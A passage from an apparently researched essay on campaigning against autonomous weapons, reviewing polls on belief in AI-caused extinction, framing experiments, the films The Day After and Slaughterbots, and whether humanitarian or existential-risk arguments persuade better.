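*Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that many Americans hold their view of autonomous weapons as a moral conviction, while others base theirs on results, especially the protection of civilians. Better software could persuade the second group without changing the first group's views.

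### What people believe about extinction by AI

Surveys give very different figures for how many people expect AI to end humanity. In Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, people had to list three possible causes of human extinction unprompted. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The group calls its method rough, and with 300 participants the latest figure could easily be off by five points.

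Asking about AI directly gives higher figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a survey in which a majority held that view. "Destroy humanity one day" sets no deadline and could mean something less than extinction, which may explain part of the gap between the two polls.

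These questions don't cover how the extinction would happen. YouGov combines robots and AI in one answer option, so someone who chose it might have been thinking of armed machines, an engineered disease or something from a film. The surveys therefore can't show whether people have a particular scenario in mind, or whether it involves autonomous weapons.

There also seems to be no experiment that compares explanations of how AI could cause extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes fairly close. It surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, asking before and after the event how large the risk is and how high a priority it should be. But everyone heard the same talk, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical of the public.

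In a larger study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from more immediate problems. In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Campaigners can probably use both arguments without one weakening the other, although years of news coverage might affect people differently from a few headlines.

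### *The Day After* and *Slaughterbots*

Films about both threats have reached far more people than reports have. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. It follows people around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear war. Missiles launch from silos near family farms, Kansas City burns, and survivors die slowly of radiation sickness while hospitals and public order collapse. A farmer learns that he should scrape off his contaminated topsoil but doesn't know where to put it.

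*The Day After*, the most-watched film about nuclear war, showed its audience blast, radiation and social collapse, but hardly touched on nuclear winter, which could threaten countries far from the fighting. Scientists were only then making the idea public, and Carl Sagan explained it in a televised discussion straight after the broadcast. The BBC's *Threads*, which nearly seven million people watched in Britain in 1984, did show darkness, failed harvests and a population that never recovers.

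William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans before and after the film's broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Many viewers already thought a nuclear war would be horrific, and the film gave them little reason to prefer one policy over another.

The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles. People often give the film some credit for the treaty, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in the same diary entry he concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent. The change of Soviet leader mattered at least as much as the film.

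*Slaughterbots*, the short film that Paul Scharre criticised, had a much smaller audience than *The Day After*. It passed two million views on YouTube soon after its release in November 2017 and has had many more since, though one person can account for several views. The film explains how its face-recognising drones kill, and does so more clearly than *The Day After* explains the effects of nuclear war. But it shows nothing that would spread the harm beyond the people the drones reach, so a viewer could understand how a massacre might happen without seeing how it could lead to human extinction.

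No survey seems to have measured opinion before and after people watched the film. Opposition in the Ipsos polls rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018. The film may have contributed, but the later poll covered a different set of countries and the campaign was active throughout. In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have influenced them, or people who already distrust such machines may enjoy films about them.

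### Choosing an argument

Most campaigners argue from law, accountability, dignity and civilian deaths, and these arguments do not depend on whether the weapons could cause extinction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is typical. It objects that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed a requirement about human judgement, and it urges governments to resist this at the UN.

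Concern about the injuries that weapons cause has led countries to ban them before, without anyone having to claim that the weapons threatened human existence. Countries banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and later agreed treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners can also point to deaths that are already happening, which are much easier to verify than a forecast.

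But these norms can weaken when people feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties, and several of Russia's European neighbours have recently left the landmine treaty. Responses to the Gallup question about rivals suggest that support for limits on autonomous weapons could weaken in the same way. The argument that these weapons make mistakes could also end up favouring them if they become more accurate than soldiers. The claim that machines should never decide to kill doesn't depend on accuracy, but in the experiments it had less influence on people who were not already convinced.

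Arguing from existential risk can weaken the reply that "our rivals will build them anyway." If autonomous weapons could start a nuclear war by accident, they would endanger the country that owns them. Ingram thinks there is strong evidence that the prospect of nuclear winter influenced Reagan and Gorbachev, who had every reason to care about their own countries' survival. Extinction would also be so much worse than most other harms that even a small but real probability of it could justify a lot of effort.

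It is less certain whether the argument would persuade people. In a poll by The Argument, only a small minority of the voters who said AI was likely to cause extinction ranked AI among their top two issues. Fear can even increase support for weapons. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as dangerous to oppose its military use, but found that these people were slightly more supportive, possibly because they thought a powerful technology was too important to leave to an enemy. Telling governments that drone swarms are as powerful as nuclear weapons could likewise make some of them want swarms.

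Critics also ask how AI would cause extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in a survey on AI's future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey stressed "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, one speaker compares such warnings to religion, saying that believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. Six other speakers saw complacency as the problem because, they said, people find it hard to fear a disaster that has never happened.

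A failed prediction can reduce trust in a warning, and sceptics of nuclear winter still cite one about oil fires. In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, but most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and the climate effects were regional. Sagan later admitted the mistake. It was weak evidence about nuclear war, because oil wells don't burn like cities, and nobody measured how much it reduced trust.

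Sagan's warning named a mechanism, so people could find out that it was wrong and learn something about smoke. Someone who claims that killer robots threaten humanity without explaining how risks their credibility in a similar way, but teaches people nothing. A diplomat who doubts the extinction claim may also start to doubt the campaign's stronger arguments, such as its evidence about civilians.

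The choice of argument should depend on which weapons a campaign wants to restrict. For drones that hunt people, the humanitarian case is enough, and adding a claim about extinction gives opponents something easy to attack. For autonomous weapons near nuclear forces, harm to civilians is a poor argument, because many of these weapons would attack only ships, aircraft or missiles. A campaigner has to explain instead how a clash between machines could turn into a nuclear war, which takes a few sentences and doesn't require claiming that the war would kill everyone.
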